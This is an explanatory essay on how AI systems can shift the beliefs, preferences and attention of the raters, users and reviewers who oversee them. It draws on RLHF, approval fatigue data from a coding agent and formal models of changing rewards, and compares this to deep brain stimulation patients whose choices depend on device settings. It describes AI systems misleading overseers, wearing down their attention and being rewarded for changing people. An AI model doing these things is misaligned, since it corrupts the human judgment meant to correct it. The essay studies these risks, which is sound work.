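# When an AI system shapes the judgment of the people who oversee it

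## How a system can change the person who judges it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people rate, approve, correct or veto what an AI system does. An overseer is anyone whose response serves to correct the system, whether a paid rater, a user, a reviewer or an auditor. Developers depend on overseers because they cannot give a computer a complete set of rules in advance for judging whether an output is good or an action is acceptable.

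Oversight works as a check only if the overseer's judgment is at least partly independent of the system under review. People who work with an AI system read its arguments, get used to how it behaves and hand over tasks they once did themselves, and their beliefs, desires and attention can change along the way. When that happens, their approval reflects both the quality of the output and the system's effect on them, and the approval alone does not show how much each contributed.

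### Where human judgment enters

The best-known starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a reward model to predict them, and finally adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why developers learn the reward from people's preferences. In a game, winning is a natural reward, but nobody has a formula for a good answer, and a crude formula can lead to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what people intended.

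As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, raters usually see two outputs and pick the better one, because numerical marks are inconsistent. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives each output y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probability that a person prefers y to y′ fits the choices people actually made:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

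Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The formula has no term for whether y is correct. If raters tend to choose the more confident of two answers, confident answers get higher scores, and the language model then produces more of them. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". Developers usually limit the damage by keeping the language model close to a reference copy. They also rely less on raters than they did in 2023, though raters still matter most for qualities that no program can check. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now train on the result of that check.

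A rater's choice is one kind of approval signal, meaning any human response that developers use to train or select a system. Recommender systems, which decide what a user of a social network or video site sees next, use many more of these signals. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, the feed-ranking code that the social network X published predicts 15 kinds of response to each post, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and combines the probabilities into a weighted score. Developers also collect approval signals from chatbot users. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that one ChatGPT update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

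AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's computer or accounts, also ask the user for permission to act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Each approval is a small act of oversight, and a user may give hundreds in a day.

Audits before release also contain approval signals. The newsletter Interconnects lists the checks OpenAI described in 2025 for a model update: automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations, and A/B tests that compare the ratings and engagement of a small group of real users. In its account of the update, OpenAI conceded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so an audit that counts such feedback has the same bias.

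### One reviewer over one year

Imagine an insurer that uses an AI assistant to draft reports on storm-damage claims. A reviewer reads the drafts every working day and approves them or sends them back, and the assistant's supplier uses her decisions in its next round of training. In January she sends back one report in eight, and by December one in fifty. The reports may have improved, but three kinds of influence on the reviewer would produce the same figures.

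She may be approving reports that mislead her. One draft takes its repair cost from the wrong building and presents it in the same assured prose as every other figure, and she signs it. This is a false approval, the acceptance of an output that is wrong. Her standards and skill are intact, and she would withdraw the approval if she saw the right invoice. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility for RLHF in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and they suggest, without testing it, that this may be because authoritative wording wins raters over despite the error. They also point out that true statements can mislead. For example, someone who wants a friend to miss a flight can talk about real plane crashes that happened recently.

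The reviewer may instead have come to want something else. In January she expected each report to list the evidence against its own conclusion. The assistant's shorter drafts were quicker to clear, and by autumn she found such lists tiresome and sent back reports that included them. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that results from contact with the system. More information will not reverse it, because it isn't based on a false belief. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she eats fast food contentedly, a result that might have horrified her at the start.

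Whether the earlier or the later person's verdict should count is a problem with its own formal literature. Existing training methods mostly avoid it by modelling a person's preferences as fixed, but in practice they still pick one version of the person. For instance, a click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, so a recommender trained on clicks over many weeks is optimised for whoever the user has become. Favouring the earlier self is not a safe default either. The reviewer may have learned over the year that the lists were padding, in which case her December standard is the better one.

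The remaining possibility is that the reviewer still wants the same things but has become worse at checking for them. Her attention can lapse within an hour. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts, but this alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are harmless and users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

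These numbers warrant some caution because the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the results in support of its decision to replace most of the prompts with an automated check. The company does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been hastier from the start. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command chosen to be obviously dangerous, and better motivation alone would probably not close the gap.

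Skill fades more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this point to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The insurer's reviewer, for example, has not assessed a claim from scratch in a year and no longer notices errors she would once have caught by feel.

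Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise while a long plan is already running. This difference makes adapting harder, but people may still manage it. Part of the evidence against the objection comes from developers' own reports of boredom and drift, and from an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how well people supervise an agent over a year.

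In practice, the three kinds of influence would mix. A tired reviewer is easier to mislead, and a reviewer who has come to like short reports gets less practice with the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that training could then create. An overseer who is no longer alert approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly, the developer counts the approval as a success, and the next version produces smoother explanations that are easier to skim. The researchers present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed product. It could arise without anyone deciding to exhaust the overseer, if what people approve differs from what they would approve after a careful look.

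### Influence, incentive and intention

Describing such a loop as the system "trying" to wear people down implies intention, which is different from influence and from an influence incentive. A system influences a person when contact with it changes what they believe, want or notice. A training objective creates an influence incentive when the behaviour that scores best under it changes the person whose responses produce the score. Intention concerns how the system arrives at its behaviour.

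Carroll, Chan and colleagues define incentives precisely with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the system's score. A system has an incentive to control a fact if a path runs from its decision through that fact to its score. For example, the post a recommender shows today changes the user's state, which affects whether she clicks tomorrow. If designers train the recommender to maximize the sum of all clicks, this path leads to its score, and it can score higher by making the user easier to please. If they train it only for today's click, the path no longer leads to its score, but the recommender still has an incentive to exploit the user's current state, for instance with an alarming headline.

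An incentive does not guarantee that the behaviour appears. Training may stop too early, there may be too little data, or the system may find another way to score well. The supplier could have trained the insurance assistant on approvals for years and taught it only to write good reports.

To judge intention, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and they hold its designers responsible either way. One definition they review, drawn from criminal law, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresaw that its action would cause the result, and the result benefits it. Checking the third condition requires knowing what the system predicts, which is rarely possible for a language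 model. Researchers have not agreed on a test.

Carroll and colleagues sort the many definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intention, covertness and harm. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. If a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she assents and coercion when she does not. They treat deception, which aims at a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Harm is the hardest axis to pin down because it requires a comparison. If the baseline is the person as she was at the start, a reader whom the news has informed counts as harmed. If it is the person she would have become without the system, the answer depends on whether she would have had another company's feed, a random one or none. Some researchers avoid choosing a baseline by treating all intentional influence as manipulation,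 but that definition also covers a program that orders exercises to teach a child mathematics.

According to Carroll and colleagues, an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A language model can pick up manipulative phrasing from novels and web pages without any reward for it. It is even clearer that oversight can suffer without an incentive. If the supplier never used the reviewer's decisions for training, the assistant would have nothing to gain from her fatigue, but she would still tire, lose practice and sign off on the wrong invoice. Removing an incentive therefore does not make the overseer reliable. Incentives still deserve attention because Carroll and colleagues expect them to account for a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice, and because designers can change them.

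### A device that alters the judgment that governs it

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) can change a patient's judgment, even though the device has no incentives or intentions. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator, usually below the collarbone. The United States approved DBS for essential tremor in 1997, for Parkinson's disease in 2002 and for dystonia, a disorder of muscle contraction, in 2003 (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, 2025, in *Deep Brain Stimulation*). Clinicians can adjust the current or switch it off, so the effects of stimulation are largely reversible. Besides movement, stimulation can affect mood, impulsivity and self-esteem, and caregivers often see changes in personality more clearly than the patient does.

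*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose clinicians raised his stimulation because he complained of worsening tremor. He had been calm and quiet, but fifteen minutes later he was agitated and talkative and could not stop laughing. He denied feeling euphoric and did not recognise how impulsive he had become. In a later filmed session, the clinicians changed the settings step by step while he completed a mood questionnaire on which lower scores mean better mood. His score fell from 51 at the usual settings to −4 when they activated one further contact on the left side, and returned to 46 when they restored the usual settings. This is a single patient, and he kept some distance from his own behaviour, speaking of doing things he both wanted and did not want to do.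 Between 4 and 15% of Parkinson's patients have episodes of elevated mood after stimulation of this brain region.

Clinicians set the stimulator partly by what the patient tells them, but a patient whose mood the current has lifted may be content with the setting that lifted it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) recounts a Dutch case in which doctors judged a man incompetent to decide about his treatment while the stimulator was on.

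None of these clinical papers discusses the people who rate or supervise AI systems, and the analogy holds only in part. A stimulator acts on brain tissue within minutes, and a clinician can turn it down and ask the patient again. The reviewer changed over a year through ordinary reading and habit, which nobody can switch off. The assistant may also have been trained on her approvals, whereas nobody trains a stimulator to please the patient. In both cases, though, the system has changed the person whose verdict should correct it, and asking that person whether they still judge well only draws on the same judgment.

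Discarding every influenced verdict would not solve the problem, because it would also discard the verdicts of experienced reviewers and of patients whom treatment has helped. We need to work out when an influenced judge's verdict is still worth having and what can protect it.

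## Patients whose verdict on a brain stimulator depended on its setting

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes the Dutch patient, a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. For three years he had been receiving stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. He was then admitted to hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, owed a lot of money and was not competent to make his own decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood, insight and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms worsened so much that he could not leave his bed, and they found no setting that prevented both the mania and the severe Parkinson's symptoms.

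That left him a choice between living in a nursing home, mentally clear but severely disabled, and living on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily tasks reasonably well. When he was not being stimulated, his doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose the stimulation and the ward. A regional psychiatric hospital then admitted him under a legal commitment, as he wished.

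*Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017), a Dutch article on the ethics of DBS in psychiatry, describes how he reached that point. For a time his doctors could choose between a lower setting, which did too little for his movement, and a higher one, at which he moved fairly well but was disinhibited and judged poorly. The margin between the two shrank as the disease progressed. The article describes a lower setting, whereas in the 2004 report he was unstimulated, so it is not certain that the current had to be completely off before he could judge again.

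### What his choice meant

Philosophers have disagreed about this man for more than a decade. Kraemer (2013), in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, argues that he had to choose between autonomy, by which she means mental competence, and authenticity, the sense of being oneself, because the stimulation made him less competent but also less alienated. She had already interpreted other Parkinson's patients in terms of alienation in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011). A reply quoted on the blog Myth of Medicine (2013) rejects this opposition. It argues that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity, so a case in which they conflict shows that doctors need to check for more than competence.

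Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, treats DBS as a trade-off between physical benefit and possible psychological harm, and according to Richter he discusses the Dutch case in terms of autonomy rather than authenticity. Richter calls the discrepancy between the two interpretations somewhat speculative and objects that Kraemer draws her conclusions from one patient's testimony. The English summary of the 2004 report gives this objection some support, because it records what the man chose and in which state he chose it, but not why, and it mentions no complaint of feeling estranged from himself. He may have wanted to feel like himself again, or just to be able to get out of bed.

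*Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) uses the case as an example of stimulation that impairs a patient's capacity to decide. This reading fits the record best. It also makes the doctors' problem easier in one respect, because the man could give a competent verdict in only one of his two states, and they followed that verdict. The summary does not record what he wanted while manic. He might have given the same answer in both states, so the case is not evidence that stimulation reversed it.

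He was competent when he chose to live in a manic state, but if anyone on the ward had later asked him whether he was content, he would have been manic when he answered. To get a second competent judgment from him, the doctors would have had to turn down the current, which would have left him bedridden again.

Cases this severe seem to be rare. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* (2021) reports a chart review of 82 patients treated with DBS, nine of whom (11%) had developed elevated mood because of the stimulation. The episodes began during or shortly after a change of settings and lasted from minutes to months. Such episodes rarely meet the diagnostic criteria for mania or for hypomania, its milder form. One 73-year-old man became disorganised and irritable as the current rose, and his speech became rapid and pressured. When his clinicians lowered the current, his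 mood settled, but he no longer had enough control over his movements. He turned it up again himself, and the pressured speech came back.

The share among all DBS patients may be lower than 11%, because clinicians mainly refer patients with severe behavioural symptoms for psychiatric evaluation, and the review did not cover everyone who had DBS in the period. The figure is also based on mood episodes, and nobody counted how many of the nine patients would have made a different decision about their treatment at another setting.

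### Losing capacity and choosing differently

Doctors judge competence against a legal standard. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) uses the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales as its example. The Act presumes that people over 16 have decision-making capacity. To find that someone lacks it, an assessor must establish that the person cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a choice, and that an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a patient may have capacity for a simple decision and lack it for a complicated one. Although these abilities vary by degree, the assessor must decide either that the patient has capacity or that they lack it.

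Stimulation can move a patient across this line in either direction. Meier and D'Sa call this a threshold effect. The Dutch patient lost capacity with the current on. Margaret, an invented patient with epilepsy, has seizures when her stimulator is off and can weigh a complex decision only when it is on.

A supra-threshold effect leaves the patient's capacity intact but changes what she chooses. Meier and D'Sa illustrate it with another fictional patient, Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and learns she has bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her either a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, or a harder one that attempts to remove it. She passes the legal test for capacity whether the stimulator is on or off, but when it is on, her mood is low and she cannot face the harder operation, which she feels confident enough to try when it is off.

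A capacity assessment cannot detect what happened to Ruth, because it checks how she decides, not what she decides. No one knows how often real patients are in her position. Meier and D'Sa cite studies that found changes in risk aversion among Parkinson's patients with DBS, and others that found changes in how many factors patients can consider and how fast they process information. Any of these changes could affect which treatment a patient chooses. But the studies measured only these parts of decision-making, and the example of a patient choosing a different operation comes from the vignette.

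### Asking the same question twice

Because clinicians can reverse most effects of DBS quickly, Meier and D'Sa propose an on/off check. If a patient with a stimulator seems to lack capacity, clinicians should switch the device to its other state at least once and assess the patient again. The Act already requires all practicable steps to help people decide for themselves, and Meier and D'Sa consider switching the device one of those steps. If the patient has capacity, clinicians should offer to switch the device and then ask for the decision again. If the two answers match, the decision is settled. Current consent procedures largely fail to account for answers that differ.

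Clinicians have to allow time between the two rounds for washout, the period an influence takes to fade after they remove it. With DBS this can take up to a few hours, depending mainly on where the electrodes are. Many psychoactive drugs stay in the body for days or weeks, so the same check is impractical for them. It could work for a short-acting drug such as methylphenidate.

Switching off the stimulator does not return the patient to their condition before surgery. The electrodes leave scars, and long stimulation may change the brain in ways that persist after the current stops. The patient also usually remembers the first answer, which Meier and D'Sa mention as a reason the second is never quite fresh. This memory also makes agreement between the two answers weaker evidence. A patient who chose the simple operation in the morning may repeat the choice in the afternoon to be consistent,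 and the clinician would conclude that the stimulation had made no difference.

The check can fail more badly than this. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man who became irritable and preoccupied with gambling after he left hospital. The stimulation that needed checking also made him refuse to come back to have his device adjusted. By the time police stopped him for dangerous driving, he was floridly manic and believed that his DBS clinicians were conspiring with senior police officials against him. Clinicians turned the stimulator off, which brought his motor symptoms back at once but was no longer enough to end the mania. They treated him on a psychiatric ward with lithium and an antipsychotic.

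Patients who have capacity may also refuse the check. Meier and D'Sa insist that a clinician can only inform these patients and make a recommendation, and that those who refuse must keep the right to decide about treatment. They also consider the check less suitable for people whose stimulator treats a psychiatric disorder, because switching it off could cause extreme distress or endanger the patient or others.

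### Five ways to settle a disagreement

When a patient with capacity gives two different answers, someone has to decide which one to act on. Meier and D'Sa describe five strategies for deciding, and it helps to apply them to Ruth's case.

Clinicians could follow the answer she gives when her stimulator is at its usual setting. Assuming it is normally on, she would have the simple operation. She would probably live with the result at the same setting at which she chose it, so she would be more likely to accept it afterwards. But if her doctors later have to reduce the current, she may again want the operation she turned down.

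Her doctors could follow her latest decision, as clinicians usually do. She would then have the harder operation, which she chose at the second consultation, with the device off. The latest decision is the one closest to the surgery, and by then the patient has had the most time to reflect and hear new evidence. But it reflects her state at only one moment, and if her doctors change the settings during the tests, she may make the final choice in a state in which she has spent very little of her life.

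Following Ruth's earliest decision would again mean the simple operation. Patients usually come to the first consultation with the device at its normal setting, so the earliest decision is often made in the regular state. However, the day a new illness brings a patient to the doctor has nothing to do with her stimulator, and on that day she has had the least time to think. This rule would also require a change in the law, because a patient who has capacity is not bound by her earlier decision. Both this rule and the rule of following her latest decision depend heavily on the order of the consultations. If the surgeons had first met Ruth with the device off, her earliest and latest decisions would have been swapped, even though she and her cancer were the same.

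The fourth strategy is to confront the patient with her own reasons. Clinicians ask her for a decision and a justification, which they write down word for word. They change the device's setting, wait, and ask for both again under otherwise identical conditions. After she answers, they show her the first justification and ask whether it changes her mind. This takes a lot of clinicians' time, but Meier and D'Sa expect it to give the most detailed picture of what she wants.

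The exercise may still not settle the matter. Patients often cannot separate the effect of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two blend into one story that seems coherent to them. Ruth would also be making her final judgment in the second state. To be fair, the clinicians would have to switch the device back and have her read the second justification in the first state. If she still gave two answers, she would have no neutral state in which to judge between them, because her stimulator is always either on or off.

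Finally, the surgeons could redesign the options until she picks the same one in both states. This would avoid the conflict, but there are medical limits to how far they can alter an operation. The more they narrow the differences between the options, the less she has to choose from, and she may end up consenting to a single plan that they made for her. If her choices become too limited, Meier and D'Sa advise going back to one of the other strategies.

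Meier and D'Sa do not say which verdict should count. That depends on what makes a preference a person's own, which philosophers disagree about and formal models of changing preferences treat differently. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, for instance, judge authenticity by a person's values over time in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, while others look at a single moment. Meier and D'Sa do warn against treating the answer with the device off as the real one, because after years of stimulation the device's influence may have become part of who the patient is.

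### The other safeguards

Clinicians have several other protections, but each covers only part of the problem. The main one is the capacity assessment, which misses changes like Ruth's. Having a stimulator does not by itself overturn the presumption that a patient has capacity, so an assessment normally begins only when somebody has another reason to doubt it. Meier and D'Sa defend this rule because presuming incapacity would threaten the autonomy of everyone who has an implant. However, the rule also means that a patient who is merely cheerful and a little rash may never be assessed.

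Meier and D'Sa would have clinicians tell patients before implantation that stimulation may affect their later decisions, and tell them again whenever they consent to another procedure. Patients should also hear that effects which are reversible at first might become permanent after long stimulation, because clinicians could then no longer undo them by switching off the stimulator before asking the patient again. This warning lets patients decide whether to take the risk before stimulation begins, but it helps them later only if they remember it. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025), a review of ten years of literature, reports that many patients had poor recall of key consent information after DBS. Desperation and inflated hopes also make it harder for patients to understand the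 information before surgery.

A patient can also give instructions in advance. An advance directive states which treatment they want if they lose capacity, and in a Ulysses contract they agree that others may override a refusal they expect to make later. The Dutch patient's decision was similar, since he consented while competent to a commitment that would hold while he was not. In England and Wales, an earlier decision does not bind a patient who still has capacity, so a directive could have guided the Dutch patient's doctors but would not help Ruth.

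Müller and colleagues hold that such documents benefit patients by letting them exercise their autonomy. Pugh replies that this assumes the person who signed and the person receiving treatment are the same. On some psychological theories of identity, they are different people if too few memories, intentions and beliefs connect them, so the document may harm somebody who never signed it. The objection is valid but probably seldom applies here, as Pugh himself thinks DBS is highly unlikely to break so many of these connections.

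The remaining safeguard is the judgment of people other than the patient. Shaw and colleagues found repeated calls for continuing dialogue, regular reassessment and the involvement of relatives. A clinician could in principle compare each of a patient's answers with the rest of the patient's life, but Meier and D'Sa doubt that most clinicians know their patients well enough to notice subtle changes. A relative might notice them, but a patient who has decision-making capacity must agree to the relative's involvement.

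Relatives also have their own wishes. In the literature that Shaw and colleagues reviewed, some patients felt liberated from their symptoms while their families mourned traits the patients had lost. Pugh cites research suggesting that people tend to see anyone's true self as good. A relative who says "this isn't really him" may therefore be expressing disapproval. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections* (2017) advises families to leave patients room to decide what shared values mean to them, because imposed values can themselves be alienating.

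### Traits, values and the limits of case reports

This would matter less if stimulation changed patients' behaviour but not their values, a distinction Pugh draws. He cites an elderly man who became aggressively hypersexual under stimulation. Once the urge had passed, the man was his normal self again and admitted that he could not control it. He still disapproved of the behaviour, so he could weigh this side effect against the benefit of treatment, and his verdict on the device deserved trust. If stimulation had altered his values, he would have judged the device by a different standard, and Pugh doubts that medical ethics gives doctors enough guidance on which verdict to respect in such a case.

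The evidence is mildly reassuring. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and Pugh reads the interviews as showing that their behavioural traits had changed but their fundamental values apparently had not. However, the sample was small, the patients had a different disorder, and they were describing themselves. Someone whose values have shifted may not notice, or may regard the new ones as obviously right. Shaw and colleagues mention a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who preferred her more "normal" self after surgery, while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views. Standard questionnaires may not settle such disagreements. In a study of 27 Parkinson's patients that Pugh cites, interviews revealed important changes that personality scales had missed.

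Case reports cannot show how common these changes are, because doctors write up the striking cases. Leentjens and colleagues warn of a high risk of publication bias when clinicians try DBS on new psychiatric conditions and publish single cases or small series. Most reports also cannot show what caused the change. Parkinson's disease progresses, doctors adjust medication after surgery, and a person who has been ill for years may struggle with being well. The Dutch case is better evidence about the cause than most, since the patient's mood and judgment recovered when his doctors changed the settings, and a slowly progressing disease would not explain that.

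The wider literature has not filled the gap. Only two of the 77 publications that Shaw and colleagues included contained original quantitative data. Ten were interview studies, and the other 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces. Pugh also reports a warning from Bluhm and colleagues that extreme cases such as mania raise different kinds of concerns from typical cases, so it may be wrong to treat them as larger versions of ordinary adjustments. Pugh recommends interviewing patients, carers and families at several points, starting before stimulation. That would give researchers a record of what patients valued beforehand, which they cannot recover by switching off the device years later.

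## Formal models of whose verdict should count

Developers have to choose which of a person's verdicts should count, a question Meier and D'Sa can leave open, because training needs a score to maximise and some version of each person has to supply it. Formal models make this choice explicit. They describe invented people and assume full knowledge of how those people change, so researchers can use them to prove that a training objective goes wrong in some case, but not to find out how often it does so in practice.

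### A person whose scores can change

Researchers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action a in a state of the world s, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on both. A fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step. The system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected total score.

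Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing preferences, let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible states of the person, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and personal state θ to s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state θ gives to a step

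How the person scores each action depends on her state, which the system's actions can change. The model also includes the score she would give any step from any state, including steps that happened while she was in a different one. It can therefore represent what the insurer's reviewer, as she was in January, would think of a report she approved in December.

θ covers everything that affects a person's evaluations, so it includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count a changed belief as a changed reward function. However, they define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would extract from her at that moment, and current methods do not separate beliefs from preferences. A misled reviewer, a tired reviewer and one whose tastes have changed would all appear in the model as a new θ. This simplifies the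 mathematics but hides differences that matter for remedies.

The main example concerns Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. His scores depend on his state:

| | Score for conspiracy content | Score for doing nothing |
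|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from a companion example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical. The outcome would be the same if doing nothing always scored 0.

Suppose Bob scores each step by the views he holds when the system acts. The first piece of conspiracy content earns −100 because he still holds his original views. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and gives +100, which brings the total to 0. The third step brings it to 100. If the system does nothing, its total is 10 after one step, 20 after two and 30 after three. Doing nothing therefore scores higher over one or two steps, but influencing Bob scores higher over three or more. Over H steps, influence earns 100(H − 2) and doing nothing earns 10H, so after ten steps the totals are 800 and 100.

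These totals combine Bob's scores from before and after he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob would give all three steps of conspiracy content −300, and the conspiracy theorist would give them +300. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by the person's preferences in every state they could reach.

Even if the scores are accurate, they establish that Bob's later enjoyment outweighs his early distress only if a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and a person's good is a sum over moments. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The original Bob also couldn't protect himself by stating a penalty large enough to cover any number of steps, because the conspiracy theorist could respond with a larger bonus, and neither would have a reason to stop.

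In the companion example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. While she is tired, she does not want nudges. Once a nudge has energised her, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. The scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no rule that looks only at the scores can give the right answer in both cases. The designer also has to judge which changes in preference are legitimate.

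### When influence pays

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a system's policy with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person may still change under inaction, and her "natural reward evolution" is the set of probabilities of the different paths she could take. A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences her. This definition includes side effects, so an objective that rewards only random behavior would count if that behavior shifted people's tastes, even if the system gained nothing from the shift.

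Their first theorem shows how general Bob's problem is. Suppose one particular action permanently moves a person into a new state, where the system can earn a higher long-run average score per step than it ever could by leaving her as she was. If training counts enough future steps, every policy that maximises the sum of her moment-by-moment scores will take that action. The system loses points once, when it changes her, and gains points at every later step, so a change that loses 1,000 points and then gains one point per step makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system does nothing, but the same reasoning applies to him. The theorem also covers changes that most people would welcome, such as a pupil coming to enjoy a subject.

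An obvious remedy is to shorten the planning horizon, the number of steps whose scores training adds together. With a horizon of two steps, changing Bob doesn't raise the system's total score. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps, since the system never learns to complete it.

However, a short horizon can create other incentives. In another example, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher score immediately, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations and lowers her later scores. A system that counts only the current step will show clickbait to any reader who still trusts it. With a longer horizon, the best policy is to show ordinary news until the last step and then clickbait, because there are no later scores left to lower. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations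 for exploring longer horizons. Adjusting the horizon alone therefore cannot protect both Bob and the news reader.

### Eight objectives and how each fails

Since changing the horizon does not solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose verdict counts. The practices in the table resemble these objectives only under simplifying assumptions. RLHF for language models appears twice because it resembles two of them. It resembles final reward because a rater judges a finished answer after reading it, and myopic reward because the rater often judges only one reply.

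| Objective | Whose verdict counts | Similar practice | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Recommenders trained on clicks over many steps | Rewards changing the person if her later scores repay the cost |
| Final reward | The person at the end, who scores every step | RLHF for language models | Ignores everything her earlier selves objected to |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, who scores every step | Learning a reward model once and then training on it | Locks in her starting views, and can still change her |
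| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Some research on recommenders | Gives up on improving on her natural course, and still permits harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves her natural evolution unchanged | None; proposed in the same paper | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the current step only | Short-horizon recommenders; RLHF for language models | Encourages clickbait and makes systems less capable |
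| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Attempts to correct for people's biases | Somebody has to choose the version, and the system can still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each comparing the policy with inaction | None; proposed in the same paper | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is worse for Bob than real-time reward. Even with one step, showing him conspiracy content changes him so that he scores that step at +100, whereas if the system does nothing, he stays the same and scores doing nothing at +10. The −100 he would have given the conspiracy content beforehand isn't counted, because only his final judgment is used. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and deception by language models may be partly a result of this kind of objective, since raters judge a persuasive answer after reading it.

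Under the initial reward objective, an AI system is scored by the reward function the person had at the start, so changing the person does not change how it is scored. This protects Bob if the developer learns his reward function before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one, the best policy keeps him one, and would draw him back in if he recovered by chance. Learning his reward function again later may not help, because by then he would ask for the same content. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained this way on a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought might encourage them, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

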